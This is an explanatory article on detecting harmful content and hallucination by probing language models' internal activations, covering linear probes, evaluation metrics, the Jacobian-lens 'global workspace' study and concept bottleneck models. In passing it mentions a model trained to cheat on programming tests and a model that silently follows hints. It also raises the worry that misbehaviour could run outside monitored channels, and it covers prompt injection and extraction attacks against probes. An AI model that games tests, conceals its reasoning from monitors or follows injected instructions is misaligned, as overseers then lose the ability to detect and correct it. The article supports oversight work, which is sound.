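# Monitoring the internal representations of language models for harmful content and hallucination

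## What a language model's internal states are and how a monitor reads them

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes which fragment is likely to come next given everything written so far, adds one, and repeats. Companies that offer such models to the public want to catch certain outputs before they do damage, such as instructions for weapons, invented facts, or replies that treat people worse because of the group they belong to. The obvious way is to check the text itself, usually with a text classifier, a second language model that judges the written conversation. The model also computes many intermediate numbers while it processes text, and internal monitoring uses a small program to inspect those numbers for signs of such outputs.

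The numbers that make up a model's internal states have no labels, and there are far too many for a person to read. A bottleneck, a narrow point through which all information from input to output must pass, would be a natural place to monitor. How useful internal monitoring can be depends partly on whether language models have a bottleneck or can be given one.

### From a sentence to lists of numbers

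Before a language model processes text, a separate program cuts it into tokens, which are fragments from a fixed vocabulary. *The difference between tokens and words* (2025) gives the example "Chuck Mangione plays the flugelhorn." The common name Chuck is a single token, the rarer Mangione splits into "Mang" and "ione", and flugelhorn splits into "fl", "ug", "el" and "horn". The split also depends on capitals and spaces, so the same word can correspond to different tokens at the start and in the middle of a sentence. OpenAI estimates that a token in ordinary English is about four characters, or three quarters of a word.

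Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, called its embedding, which the model learned in training. In gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, the vocabulary holds 201,088 tokens and each list is 2,880 numbers long, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). So "Mang" enters the model as the same 2,880 numbers wherever it occurs. At this stage the numbers represent only the fragment, not the fact that it begins a surname here or that the person plays a brass instrument.

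Context comes in through the layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, the design that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture, and a transformer is a stack of similar layers (36 of them in gpt-oss-120b). Every layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: for each position it computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, forms a weighted sum of what it finds there, and adds the result to the list at the current position. A feed-forward network then takes each position by itself, transforms its list, and adds that result as well. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the full equations. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the list for one token after *k* layers comes to

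h = e + a₁ + f₁ + a₂ + f₂ + … + aₖ + fₖ

where *e* is the embedding, and *a* and *f* are what attention and the feed-forward network contributed at each layer.

Because the formula contains only additions, whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running total the residual stream. They described it as a communication channel that layers use to pass results to one another and that does no processing of its own.

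An activation is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. Many papers call it a hidden state or a representation. Some also use "activation" for numbers inside the feed-forward network, but here it means those in the residual stream, which monitors usually read. Counting one activation per layer, gpt-oss-120b produces 36 × 2,880 = 103,680 numbers per token, or about a million for a ten-token sentence. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) lists Meta's Llama 70B as having 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per activation, which makes more than 650,000 numbers per token.

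In these models, attention at each position has no access to later text, so the activation at "Chuck" is the same whether the sentence goes on to mention flugelhorns or firearms. At "the", attention can draw on "Chuck", "Mang", "ione" and "plays", and the activation may well carry information suggesting that a musical instrument will follow. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes that only the last position has access to the entire input. A monitor that scores an early token is therefore scoring unfinished text, and a low score can be correct for an innocent opening even when the conversation later becomes harmful.

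After the last layer, the model multiplies the final list of activations at the last position by another table of learned numbers to get a score for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. After "Chuck Mangione plays the", a model that has learned which instrument he plays should give a high probability to "fl", the start of "flugelhorn". The program picks a token, appends it, and computes a new column of activations for it. Users see only the tokens. Whoever runs the model can also read the intermediate activations, but customers who access it over the internet generally cannot.

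### The linear probe

A probe is a small classifier that a developer trains on a model's activations while the model itself stays unchanged. The simplest kind, the linear probe, is one line long:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here *h* is the activation and *w* is a list of weights of the same length. The product w · h is the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products. The offset *b* is a single number, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training finds the *w* and *b* that bring *p* close to 1 on examples of what the monitor should detect and close to 0 on the rest. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, start from this formula to build a detector of harmful exchanges and apply it at every token, so the score can change during a reply.

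Suppose that activations had three numbers instead of thousands, and that training had produced w = (1.5, 0.5, −2.0) and b = −0.5. For a token with the activation h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), the product is

w · h = (1.5 × 2.0) + (0.5 × −1.0) + (−2.0 × 0.5) = 3.0 − 0.5 − 1.0 = 1.5

Adding *b* gives 1.0, and sigmoid(1.0) is about 0.73. The probe flags this token if the alarm level is 0.5 but not if it is 0.8. A real conversation has hundreds or thousands of tokens, each with its own score, so the builder also needs a rule for combining the scores, such as taking the average or the maximum.

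A linear probe weighs all the numbers together because there is reason not to expect any single number to stand for violence or falsehood. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the layers to match, and get a model that behaves identically although every individual entry has changed. A direction in the space, which is what *w* picks out, rotates with the stream and keeps its meaning, while entry number 17 now holds something different. A linear probe assumes that the property of interest lies at least roughly along such a direction. Where it doesn't, builders replace the weighted sum with a small neural network.

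Probes need little extra computation because the model already computes *h* to produce its next token. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) notes that the activations are available "at no additional computational cost". A linear probe on one layer of gpt-oss-120b would have 2,881 learned numbers, while the model uses about 5.1 billion parameters for each token, nearly two million times as many. A text classifier has to process the conversation from scratch, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that a classifier about as capable as the model it watches can double the computing bill. To train a probe, someone has to collect labelled examples and run them through the model. Because a probe fits the activations of one model at one layer, a new version of the model may need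 a new probe.

The technique began as a research tool. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of image-classification networks to see how the representation changed with depth. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, which take readings without affecting what they measure. Each probe computed softmax(Wh + b), which handles any number of classes and reduces to the sigmoid version when there are two.

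They also point out that processing cannot add information about the input, so a deep layer never holds more of it than an earlier one, but processing can make the information easier to extract. They compare a photograph of a lion with the raw code of an image file. The code contains more information, but only the picture helps someone who has to decide quickly whether to run. When a linear probe works, then, the layer holds the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The information may still be there in a more complex form if the probe fails.

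Probes began as a research tool. Ten years later, Kramár and colleagues report that Google DeepMind has deployed them against misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini.

### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

Someone must set a threshold to turn a probe's score into a decision. The table shows nine invented replies, each with a human reviewer's label, the probe's score, and the outcome at a threshold of 0.5.

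| Reply | Reviewer's label | Probe score | Flagged at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 0.95 | yes |
| B | harmful | 0.80 | yes |
| C | harmless | 0.70 | yes |
| D | harmful | 0.60 | yes |
| E | harmless | 0.40 | no |
| F | harmful | 0.30 | no |
| G | harmless | 0.20 | no |
| H | harmless | 0.15 | no |
| I | harmless | 0.10 | no |

Recall is the share of harmful replies that the monitor flags. It flags A, B and D but misses F, so recall is 3/4, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, which is one of five (reply C), or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful. Here it is also 75%, since three of the four flagged replies are harmful. Precision depends heavily on how common harmful replies are.

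Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more harmful replies. At 0.75 it flags only A and B, so there are no false alarms, but recall drops to 50%. At 0.25 it catches all four harmful replies but wrongly flags two of the five harmless ones. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure when bad cases are rare. Google's guide to these measures notes that if 1% of cases are positive, a classifier that never flags anything is 99% accurate despite being useless.

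To compare two monitors without first fixing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. According to Google's *Classification*, the area beneath it is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. The table has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. A and B each outscore all five harmless replies, D outscores four and F three, which makes 17 of 20, an AUROC of 0.85. A monitor that scores replies at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

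AUROC is more useful in research papers than to operators. It takes every threshold into account, including ones at which a fifth or a half of innocent users would set off an alarm, too many for any public service. Two monitors with the same AUROC can differ considerably at strict thresholds, so recall at a stated false positive rate is more informative for anyone who plans to deploy one.

### Monitoring, auditing and where to read

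People use the same tools for two different jobs. One is monitoring, which means scoring every output as the model produces it. Many monitors also score the user's request, and Kramár and colleagues study only the scoring of requests. A monitor has to keep up with the model and act without waiting for a person. When the score passes the threshold, the system can stop the reply or send the case to a slower but better check. A monitor's errors affect users directly, by interrupting a conversation or letting a harmful answer through.

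Auditing means examining a model, or a sample of its outputs, after the fact. An auditor may take days, use tools that are impractical in live use, and check one method against another. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents one such tool, in which one model turns an activation into readable text and another rebuilds the activation from that text. Anthropic uses the tool in audits before release. It writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, and Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript. Probes can be used for both live monitoring and auditing, since an auditor can run one over stored conversations.

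A monitor can read a small part of a language model's internal state or a compressed version of it, and there are three main candidates. The first is a single activation, which represents one token at one layer. It is available in any transformer without retraining, but it is small only compared with the rest of the model. It still holds thousands of unlabelled numbers, and later tokens can also draw on other positions. The second is a concept layer, whose units stand for things a person has named. A developer has to design the model so that its predictions pass through this layer. The third is a compressed version of the model's activations, produced afterwards without changing the model. This can be a short list of active features or, as in Anthropic's tool, a paragraph of text.

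## Whether an ordinary model has a bottleneck, and which layers and tokens to read

A single activation is the easiest thing to monitor, but it isn't a bottleneck. Suppose a probe reads the activation at "the" in "Chuck Mangione plays the" after layer 20 of 36. Even if that activation held nothing about the musician, and the probe therefore found nothing, attention in layer 21 could still copy the information from "ione" in time to make "fl", the start of the instrument's name, the most likely next token.

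Taken together, the activations at all positions after layer 20 do form a bottleneck. Layer 21 computes its results from them and its own fixed weights, layer 22 does the same with the activations after layer 21, and so on up to the scores for the next token. Layers in a standard transformer read from and write to the residual stream and have no other channel, so no connection from an earlier layer can bypass layer 20. Neel Nanda (2026) calls the residual stream "a bottleneck between layers" in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. In this strict sense, an ordinary language model has a bottleneck after every layer.

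This holds only if the set of activations is complete, and during a reply that includes the activations of the tokens generated so far. Some newer designs carry more than one list of numbers per token. *R-lens* (2026) notes that the state between layers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a matrix, so the bottleneck would be the whole matrix at every position.

All the information that later layers receive passes through the activations at one layer, but these have so much capacity that the model doesn't have to condense the text into something simple there. A token from gpt-oss-120b's vocabulary of 201,088 entries carries at most 17.6 bits of information. An activation of 2,880 numbers, at 16 bits each, has room for 46,080 bits, about 2,600 times as much.

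### The data processing inequality

A theorem from information theory makes the argument exact. Let *X* be the input text, *H* the activations at all positions after some layer, and *Y* the next token. The model computes the probabilities for *Y* from *H* alone, and the random draw that picks the token doesn't depend on the input in any other way. The three therefore form a chain:

X → H → Y

The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing *B* reduces uncertainty about *A*, on average. It is zero if the two are independent. For any chain of this form, the data processing inequality holds:

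I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; H)

In words, the output cannot contain more information about the input than the activations do. The proof is short. One can split the information that *H* and *Y* jointly hold about *X* in two ways:

I(X; H) + I(X; Y | H) = I(X; Y) + I(X; H | Y)

The second term on the left is the information *Y* adds when *H* is already known. It is zero because *Y* depends on *X* only through *H*. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

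A monitor is usually after some property *Z* of the request, such as whether the user wants instructions for a weapon. The chain then starts one step earlier, and

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; H) ≤ I(Z; X)

Suppose that half the requests in a test set ask for weapons, so that whether a request does so is one bit of information. If the model refuses exactly those requests, its output reveals the whole bit, and the activations at every layer must contain it too, because a model cannot treat two kinds of request differently unless their activations differ at every layer. The right half of the formula is the limit that Alain and Bengio pointed out, that processing cannot add information about the input. A good enough reader of the text, who could run the model if necessary, would therefore find everything that a probe can.

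The theorem does not cover how hard the decoding is. For example, harmful requests might give two numbers in an activation the same sign, while harmless ones give them opposite signs. Those two numbers then fully determine whether a request is harmful. But a linear probe, which relies on a weighted sum, cannot separate (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and classifies at most three of the four correctly. A small network that in effect multiplies the two numbers classifies all four correctly.

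The inequality also doesn't imply that the model represents whether its output is true. Suppose a reply gives the wrong birth year for a musician. Once the model has written the year, its activations contain both the question and the answer, and anyone with the birth certificate could tell that the reply is false. But the model's layers may not have compared the year with anything. If the model produces wrong years the same way it produces right ones, a probe may have no internal difference to find. Researchers have to test whether there is a difference for each kind of error.

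The guarantee also applies only to a monitor that reads all of *H*. A probe that reads one position, or an average over positions, processes *H* further, and by the same inequality that step can lose information but cannot add any. Nearly all practical monitors reduce *H* in some such way, so a smaller channel inside the model would be very useful for monitoring.

### A smaller channel: the global workspace study

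Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) have found a candidate for such a bottleneck. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they argue that Claude models use a small part of each activation for content that the models can report on and reason with. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a limited selection of its contents available to many specialised processes at once.

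Their instrument, the Jacobian lens, turns an activation into a ranked list of tokens, mostly words or pieces of words. It estimates which tokens the model would become more likely to produce, now or later in the text, if someone nudged the activation slightly. For a single prompt the answer is a table of derivatives, called a Jacobian. It records how much each number in the final activation at position *t′* changes when each number in the activation at layer *ℓ* and position *t* changes a little. That table mixes the model's general tendency to voice a concept with whatever the concept happens to be doing in that prompt. To isolate the general part, the researchers average over positions, over all later positions that the nudge can affect, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

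J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t   (for t′ ≥ t)

The result is one square table per layer. To read an activation *h*, they multiply it by this table, rescale it, and apply *W*, the table with which the model itself turns final activations into scores for the vocabulary:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

Apart from the rescaling, each token's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*. The lens is therefore much like a set of linear probes, one for each vocabulary entry, except that its weights come from the model's derivatives rather than from labelled examples. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and applies *W* directly, which works tolerably in late layers but poorly in early ones.

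In the middle layers, about 25 of these token directions are active at a typical position, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activation. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that a few of these directions can express. Its capacity seems to be small. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far appeared in the readout at a time, however long the list grew.

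A component's small size doesn't show that it is important, so the more interesting experiments change the component and check whether the answer changes. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider component with the ant component, while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden middle step, such swaps produced the answer that fits the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

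Those swaps don't show whether other parts of the activation would have worked just as well. To check, the researchers derived a direction for each hidden concept without the lens, from average activations over prompts that imply the concept. They then split that direction into its J-space part, roughly 10 to 15% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's J-space part at its original value, the answer changed in only 6%. So most of the remainder's effect came through the J-space. For this kind of reasoning, the J-space is close to a bottleneck, one that developed in training rather than by design.

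Other tasks bypass it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the Spanish component for French. The model then identified the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. In another test, the model broke lines at the right width, although no numbers appeared in the readout until someone asked how long the line was.

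A broader test showed the same pattern. Removing the ten most active token directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy nearly to zero on questions with a hidden step but barely hurt performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions.

The J-space is therefore not a bottleneck in the sense of the data processing inequality. At least nine tenths of the variation lies outside it, attention can carry that remainder to later tokens, and routine processing uses it. Gurnee and colleagues decline to claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch misbehaviour, since sufficiently practised misbehaviour might run outside it. The same worry applies to ordinary harmful content, some of which may well be routine for the model. Continuing a text in a hostile tone, for instance, looks more like continuing one in Spanish than like working out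 how many legs a spider has. The lens can also surface only concepts that correspond to a single token. In a test scenario involving blackmail, for example, it showed the fragment "black".

The lens can still reveal things that the output doesn't show. In one audit, a tester fed Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, and the model's reply ignored them without comment. The lens readout at the tokens of those results included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had classed them as a prompt injection, meaning instructions or other material planted to divert it. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and wrote his review at Anthropic's request, found this case impressive because he would not have thought of that explanation himself. He and two junior researchers reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 prompts to compute the lens.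 He expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives, and he considers it more useful for generating hypotheses than for confirming them.

There is not yet good evidence that the lens works as a detector. A reader who replied to Nanda's review tested it on a small Qwen model that silently followed hints. The lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a baseline that uses only word frequencies, and this gap was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance. Model size may matter too. *J-Lens*, an attempt to replicate the method on the much older and smaller GPT-2, found that the lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested.

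### Which layers to read

Since the complete activations at any layer form a bottleneck, there is no theoretical reason to prefer one layer over another, except that earlier layers contain at least as much information as later ones. Layers also differ in how much of this information a simple probe can extract, which has to be measured.

Cunningham and colleagues made the comparison on Claude Sonnet 4, using linear probes to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each token, they concatenated the activations from the chosen layers and trained the probe on the result. They tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract such information from a model, and set each probe's threshold to give a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded when the probe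 read all layers, and the rate was higher in every test with fewer layers.

If one layer already contains everything that can affect the output, it seems odd that reading other layers helps. A linear probe finds only what is represented along a direction, and different layers may represent different things that way. The probe also scores each token from that token's own activations, and by a later layer attention may have brought in content from elsewhere in the text. Using more numbers could also average out noise. The comparison doesn't show which of these explanations apply, and it covers only one model, one kind of harm and a fixed set of recorded attacks.

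Cunningham and colleagues calculate that even a probe on all layers takes almost no compute to run. The extra layers are more of a problem in training, because the builder has to store or reload their activations. At two bytes per number, a conversation of 100,000 tokens in gpt-oss-120b produces about 20.7 gigabytes of activations from all 36 layers and 0.6 gigabytes from one.

Kramár and colleagues read only one fixed layer, from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is cheaper than reading all of them. Even so, training on long texts raised their costs more than tenfold, mainly because of memory traffic. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, so comparing their error rates with those for Claude wouldn't show how much accuracy is lost by reading a single layer. Where storage allows, the evidence favours reading all layers.

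The workspace study offers some support for choosing a middle layer if a builder can monitor only one. In Sonnet 4.5, the readouts were mostly noise in the first third of the model, carried lasting and abstract content from about 38% to 92% of the way through, and mainly reflected the next token after that. In one check that didn't rely on the lens, the researchers fed the model blends of two country names. Activations in the earlier layers tracked the proportions of the blend, but from about the 38% mark on, they settled sharply on one country or the other.

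But early layers also contain readable information. *R-lens* keeps the same averaging but changes how the derivatives pass back through the model, so that fewer errors build up. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, it surfaced "Japan" at layer 2, while the original lens did not do so until layer 14. Linear probes trained to tell ten concepts apart usually succeeded in even earlier layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a further version that computes separate Jacobians for groups of similar activations and largely discards the noisy groups. It recovers hidden intermediate steps more reliably than either predecessor. A blank readout from an early layer may therefore mean that the lens missed information that was there, and the best layer for detecting a fault such as hallucination could be a different one.

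### Which tokens to read

The last token of the prompt is the natural place to judge a request. It is the only position in the prompt that can attend to the whole request, and it can be scored before the model generates any output, so the system can refuse without showing the user anything. However, this score can't catch a reply that goes wrong later. For example, the answer to a legitimate question about how pesticides work may drift into nerve agents after 300 tokens.

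The relevant signal may also appear earlier in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues tested a prompt in which a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the readout contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When the dose was a normal 1,000 mg, it contained "safe" and "safely". For the same model before its training as an assistant, the readout contained no such assessments, only words such as "pain" and "feels". An assistant model apparently begins to assess a message while still processing it. Nanda mentions a related hypothesis that models collect the content of a sentence at its punctuation for later tokens to use, which would make full stops and line breaks good places to read.

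Reading every prompt token avoids having to guess which ones to read, but averaging their scores fails on long texts. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, of which 20 are harmful and score +5 while the rest score −1. The average is −0.988, and no usable threshold will separate that from the −1 it would have been without the harmful passage. Kramár and colleagues tried taking the highest score, which in this example is +5. One stray token can then set off an alarm, so they also tried averaging within windows of ten tokens and taking the highest window average. A weighted average, in which the probe learns which tokens to count most, gave too many false alarms on long prompts.

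For some faults, the start of the reply is more revealing than the text around it. Gurnee and colleagues gave 40 ordinary coding requests to a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. They counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the readout at three places: the colon after "Assistant", a forced first word "I", and the first 20 tokens of the model's own reply, averaged. These words were most frequent at "I" and less frequent in the average, and the readout of a comparison model without the training contained almost none. Forcing the first word changes the reply, so this method suits an audit or a separate computation whose output no user sees.

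Only a monitor that scores the generated tokens can catch harm that arises in the reply. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built scores these tokens, so the system can stop a reply when it becomes harmful. They average the scores over 16 tokens in training and use a running average in deployment, so that an isolated spike doesn't block a harmless conversation. This smoothing delays detection a little, so the user may see the first words of the harmful passage unless the operator briefly delays displaying the text.

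## Architectures that make inspection easier or harder

A developer who controls training can add a concept layer, with units for named concepts such as violence or sarcasm. A monitor could then read those units directly, instead of using a separate probe to interpret unlabeled activations. This works only if the information that determines the output passes through those units, and if the units encode it as the concepts they are named for.

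### The concept bottleneck model

Researchers had tried such layers by 2009, but current work follows the version that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built for images. They split a network into two parts. The first part, *g*, turns the input *x* into a short list of concept scores, and the second, *f*, turns those scores into a prediction:

x → ĉ = g(x) → ŷ = f(ĉ)

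In one test, *x* is an X-ray of a knee, the scores describe ten things that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the prediction is the severity of arthritis. In another, the network scores 112 attributes of a bird, such as wing colour, and names one of 200 species. Since *f* never receives the picture, it can use only the information in the scores.

Training needs examples with labels for both the concepts and the final answer. Joint training minimises two kinds of error at once:

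L = L_task(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

λ sets how much weight training gives the concepts. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer has no particular meaning. Independent training instead fits *g* to the concept labels and separately fits *f* with those labels as input, so *f* never learns from the scores *g* produces.

To correct a concept, a person overwrites its score and runs *f* again. Suppose that *f* is a simple weighted sum:

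grade = 0.5 + 1.5 × spur + 1.0 × narrowing

If the network scores a knee 0.9 for a bone spur and 0.2 for narrowing, the predicted grade is 2.05. A radiologist who sees that the apparent spur is a flaw in the image can replace the 0.9 with 0, which lowers the predicted grade to 0.7. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network.

An auditor can use the same edit to test whether the output depends on the concept. A probe can't test this, because it shows only that a concept is readable. Concepts were also easier to read in the bottleneck models, which got 3.1 to 3.4% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 9.3% for linear probes on an ordinary network. On X-rays, the jointly trained bottleneck model did slightly better than the ordinary one, but on birds it got the species wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary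 model. Independent training raised that error to 24.0%.

### Leakage

Joint training did so much better than independent training on birds that the result is a little suspicious. One possible reason is leakage, where information passes through or around a concept layer without being expressed by the named concepts.

Suppose a content filter has a single concept, "mentions a weapon", and predicts whether a text gives harmful instructions. Of the texts that mention a weapon, half are news reports and half are instructions. Joint training could lead *g* to score every such news report 0.70 and every set of instructions 0.71. An auditor would read both scores as "probably mentions a weapon", which is correct. But *f* can be very sensitive to the second decimal:

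p = sigmoid(1000 × (ĉ − 0.705))

A score of 0.70 gives sigmoid(−5), or 0.7%, and a score of 0.71 gives sigmoid(5), or 99.3%. The filter separates the two kinds of text almost perfectly, using a difference unrelated to whether a weapon appears. The concept loss does little to prevent this, because the usual penalty, −ln(ĉ), is 0.357 for the first score and 0.342 for the second.

Leakage also spoils corrections. If the auditor confirms that a news report mentions a weapon and sets the score to 1, *f* computes sigmoid(295) and wrongly flags the report as harmful, even though the corrected score is accurate.

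In practice, concept scores carry information beyond the concept they are meant to measure. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari et al., 2024) gives the example of a bird without a grey breast. A person would score "grey breast" as 0, but a network might score it 0.2 because the bird has a grey head, which is a hint about the species.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the scores ĉ add about the label *y* once the yes-or-no concepts *c* are known:

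I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Among the texts that mention a weapon, *c* is always 1 and leaves one bit of uncertainty about the label, while the score leaves none, so the leakage is one bit. With many concepts and continuous scores, researchers can only estimate these quantities. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the stability of its estimate depended on the classifier used to compute it.

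*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes networks trained on artificial data whose concepts were deliberately unrelated to the label. The networks still classified accurately when they could use fractional concept scores. When the researchers rounded the scores to 0 or 1, accuracy fell to about 0.5, which is chance.

A low leakage figure can mislead, however. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs. One of them, ECBM, leaked by far the least, at 0.0017 compared with 0.05 to 0.11 for the others. ECBM predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concept scores did not have to carry any extra information.

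Rounding and independent training both reduce leakage, but they usually make the model less accurate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model with no concept for scales will struggle to recognise reptiles unless the missing information gets through some other way. The paper shows that a model with leakage can still respond well to corrections if training also penalises wrong answers when all concepts have their true values. This seems a reasonable defence of leakage in a classifier whose users want accurate answers. It helps an auditor less, because harmful content may well be in the information that the concepts don't express.

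### CB-LLM

Labelling every training example with concepts is expensive (*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2026), and text needs far more concepts than X-rays do. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues automated the labelling in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024). Their system, CB-LLM, has one version that classifies text and another that generates it.

For classification, ChatGPT listed concepts typical of each class, giving 208 to 476 per dataset. A second model scored how similar each text was to each concept, and a concept layer on top of a small language model learned to reproduce these scores. A linear layer then predicted the class from the concept layer's scores. Accuracy was within about half a percentage point of an ordinary fine-tuned model's on all four datasets, and slightly higher on two.

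Before training the concept layer, Sun and colleagues set a text's label to zero for every concept that ChatGPT had listed for a class other than the text's true one. If "overpriced" came from the list for negative reviews, it would be labeled zero for every positive review, including one that complains about the price. This correction raised accuracy by 3.5 points on average, but some of the gain may be leakage because the correction used the true class to set the concept labels.

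Still, the units affect the output roughly as expected. When Sun and colleagues switched off the "overpriced" unit in the model for restaurant and shop reviews, 2,726 predictions changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of those reviews as complaining about prices.

Generating text is harder because no list of concepts determines the next word. The text-generating version, built on Llama3-8B, therefore adds a layer of unnamed units beside the concept layer and computes each next token from both. Ordinary training does not prevent the model from relying on the unnamed units and ignoring the concepts.

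To prevent this, Sun and colleagues trained a small linear classifier to guess the concept from the unnamed units, while training those units to make it guess at random. The table shows the effects of this adversarial training. Detection is the share of texts for which the right concept unit was most active. Steering is the share of generated texts that matched a concept after the researchers set its unit to a high value.

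| Dataset | Detection, with adversarial training | Detection, without | Steering, with | Steering, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 96.4% | 96.8% | 82% | 57% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 98.6% | 98.3% | 95% | 69% |
| AG News (four news topics) | 94.4% | 94.2% | 85% | 52% |
| DBpedia (14 categories) | 99.2% | 99.3% | 76% | 21% |

Detection was equally good with and without the adversarial training, but without it the units influenced the text much less. A named unit can therefore be an excellent detector even when the model's output depends mostly on other information, so high detection accuracy is not evidence that the concept layer is a bottleneck.

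Even with adversarial training, the separation may be incomplete. The classifier that checks the unnamed units is linear, so it can miss information encoded nonlinearly. The text was also somewhat less fluent on three of the four datasets, by a measure based on how well another language model could predict it.

For harmful content, Sun and colleagues trained a chatbot with four named units. Two detect whether a request is benign or harmful, and two control whether the reply is benign or toxic. The chatbot classified 99.96% of test requests correctly, and its replies followed the control units in 91% of cases. These results are strong, but the test was narrow. Accuracy doesn't give the false positive rate, and harmful requests from a known collection are probably easier to recognise than disguised ones. Anyone with access to the control units could also use them to make the chatbot toxic.

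### Steerling

CB-LLM's news model has four concepts, while Steerling-8B, built by the interpretable-model company Guide Labs, has more than 100,000. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B in detail. The model has about 8 billion parameters and learned its concepts during its original training on 1.35 trillion tokens, rather than in a later adjustment.

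Steerling's concept names came from an automated pipeline. A language model attached about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages, and clustering reduced the tags to just over 33,000 concepts, each with a label and a description. Another model then marked which concepts appear in each passage of the training data. Steerling also has about three times as many unnamed concepts, which it formed during training.

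The concept module sits after the last layer. It takes the final activation *h* and splits it into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is the sum of the named concepts, each a learned direction multiplied by a score between 0 and 1, and û is the same sum for the unnamed concepts. The residual ε is h − k̂ − û. The model scores possible tokens from h̄ in the usual way, so each token's score is exactly the sum of a named, an unnamed and a residual contribution.

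Substituting the definition of ε into the formula gives h̄ = h, so the module passes on exactly the activation it received unless someone edits a concept. Only training, therefore, can push content out of the residual and into the concepts. Madsen and colleagues did this by randomly deleting the residual during training and by adding penalties for missing a labelled concept, for failing to rebuild what the named concepts leave out, and for overlap between the named and unnamed parts. To limit leakage, they also fed in the true concepts instead of the predicted ones for much of the training.

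The labels mark which concepts a passage contains but not where. Training therefore rewards the model if at least one token in the passage activates the concept. A single token could score low even in a passage that contains the concept, so a monitor should combine scores over the passage.

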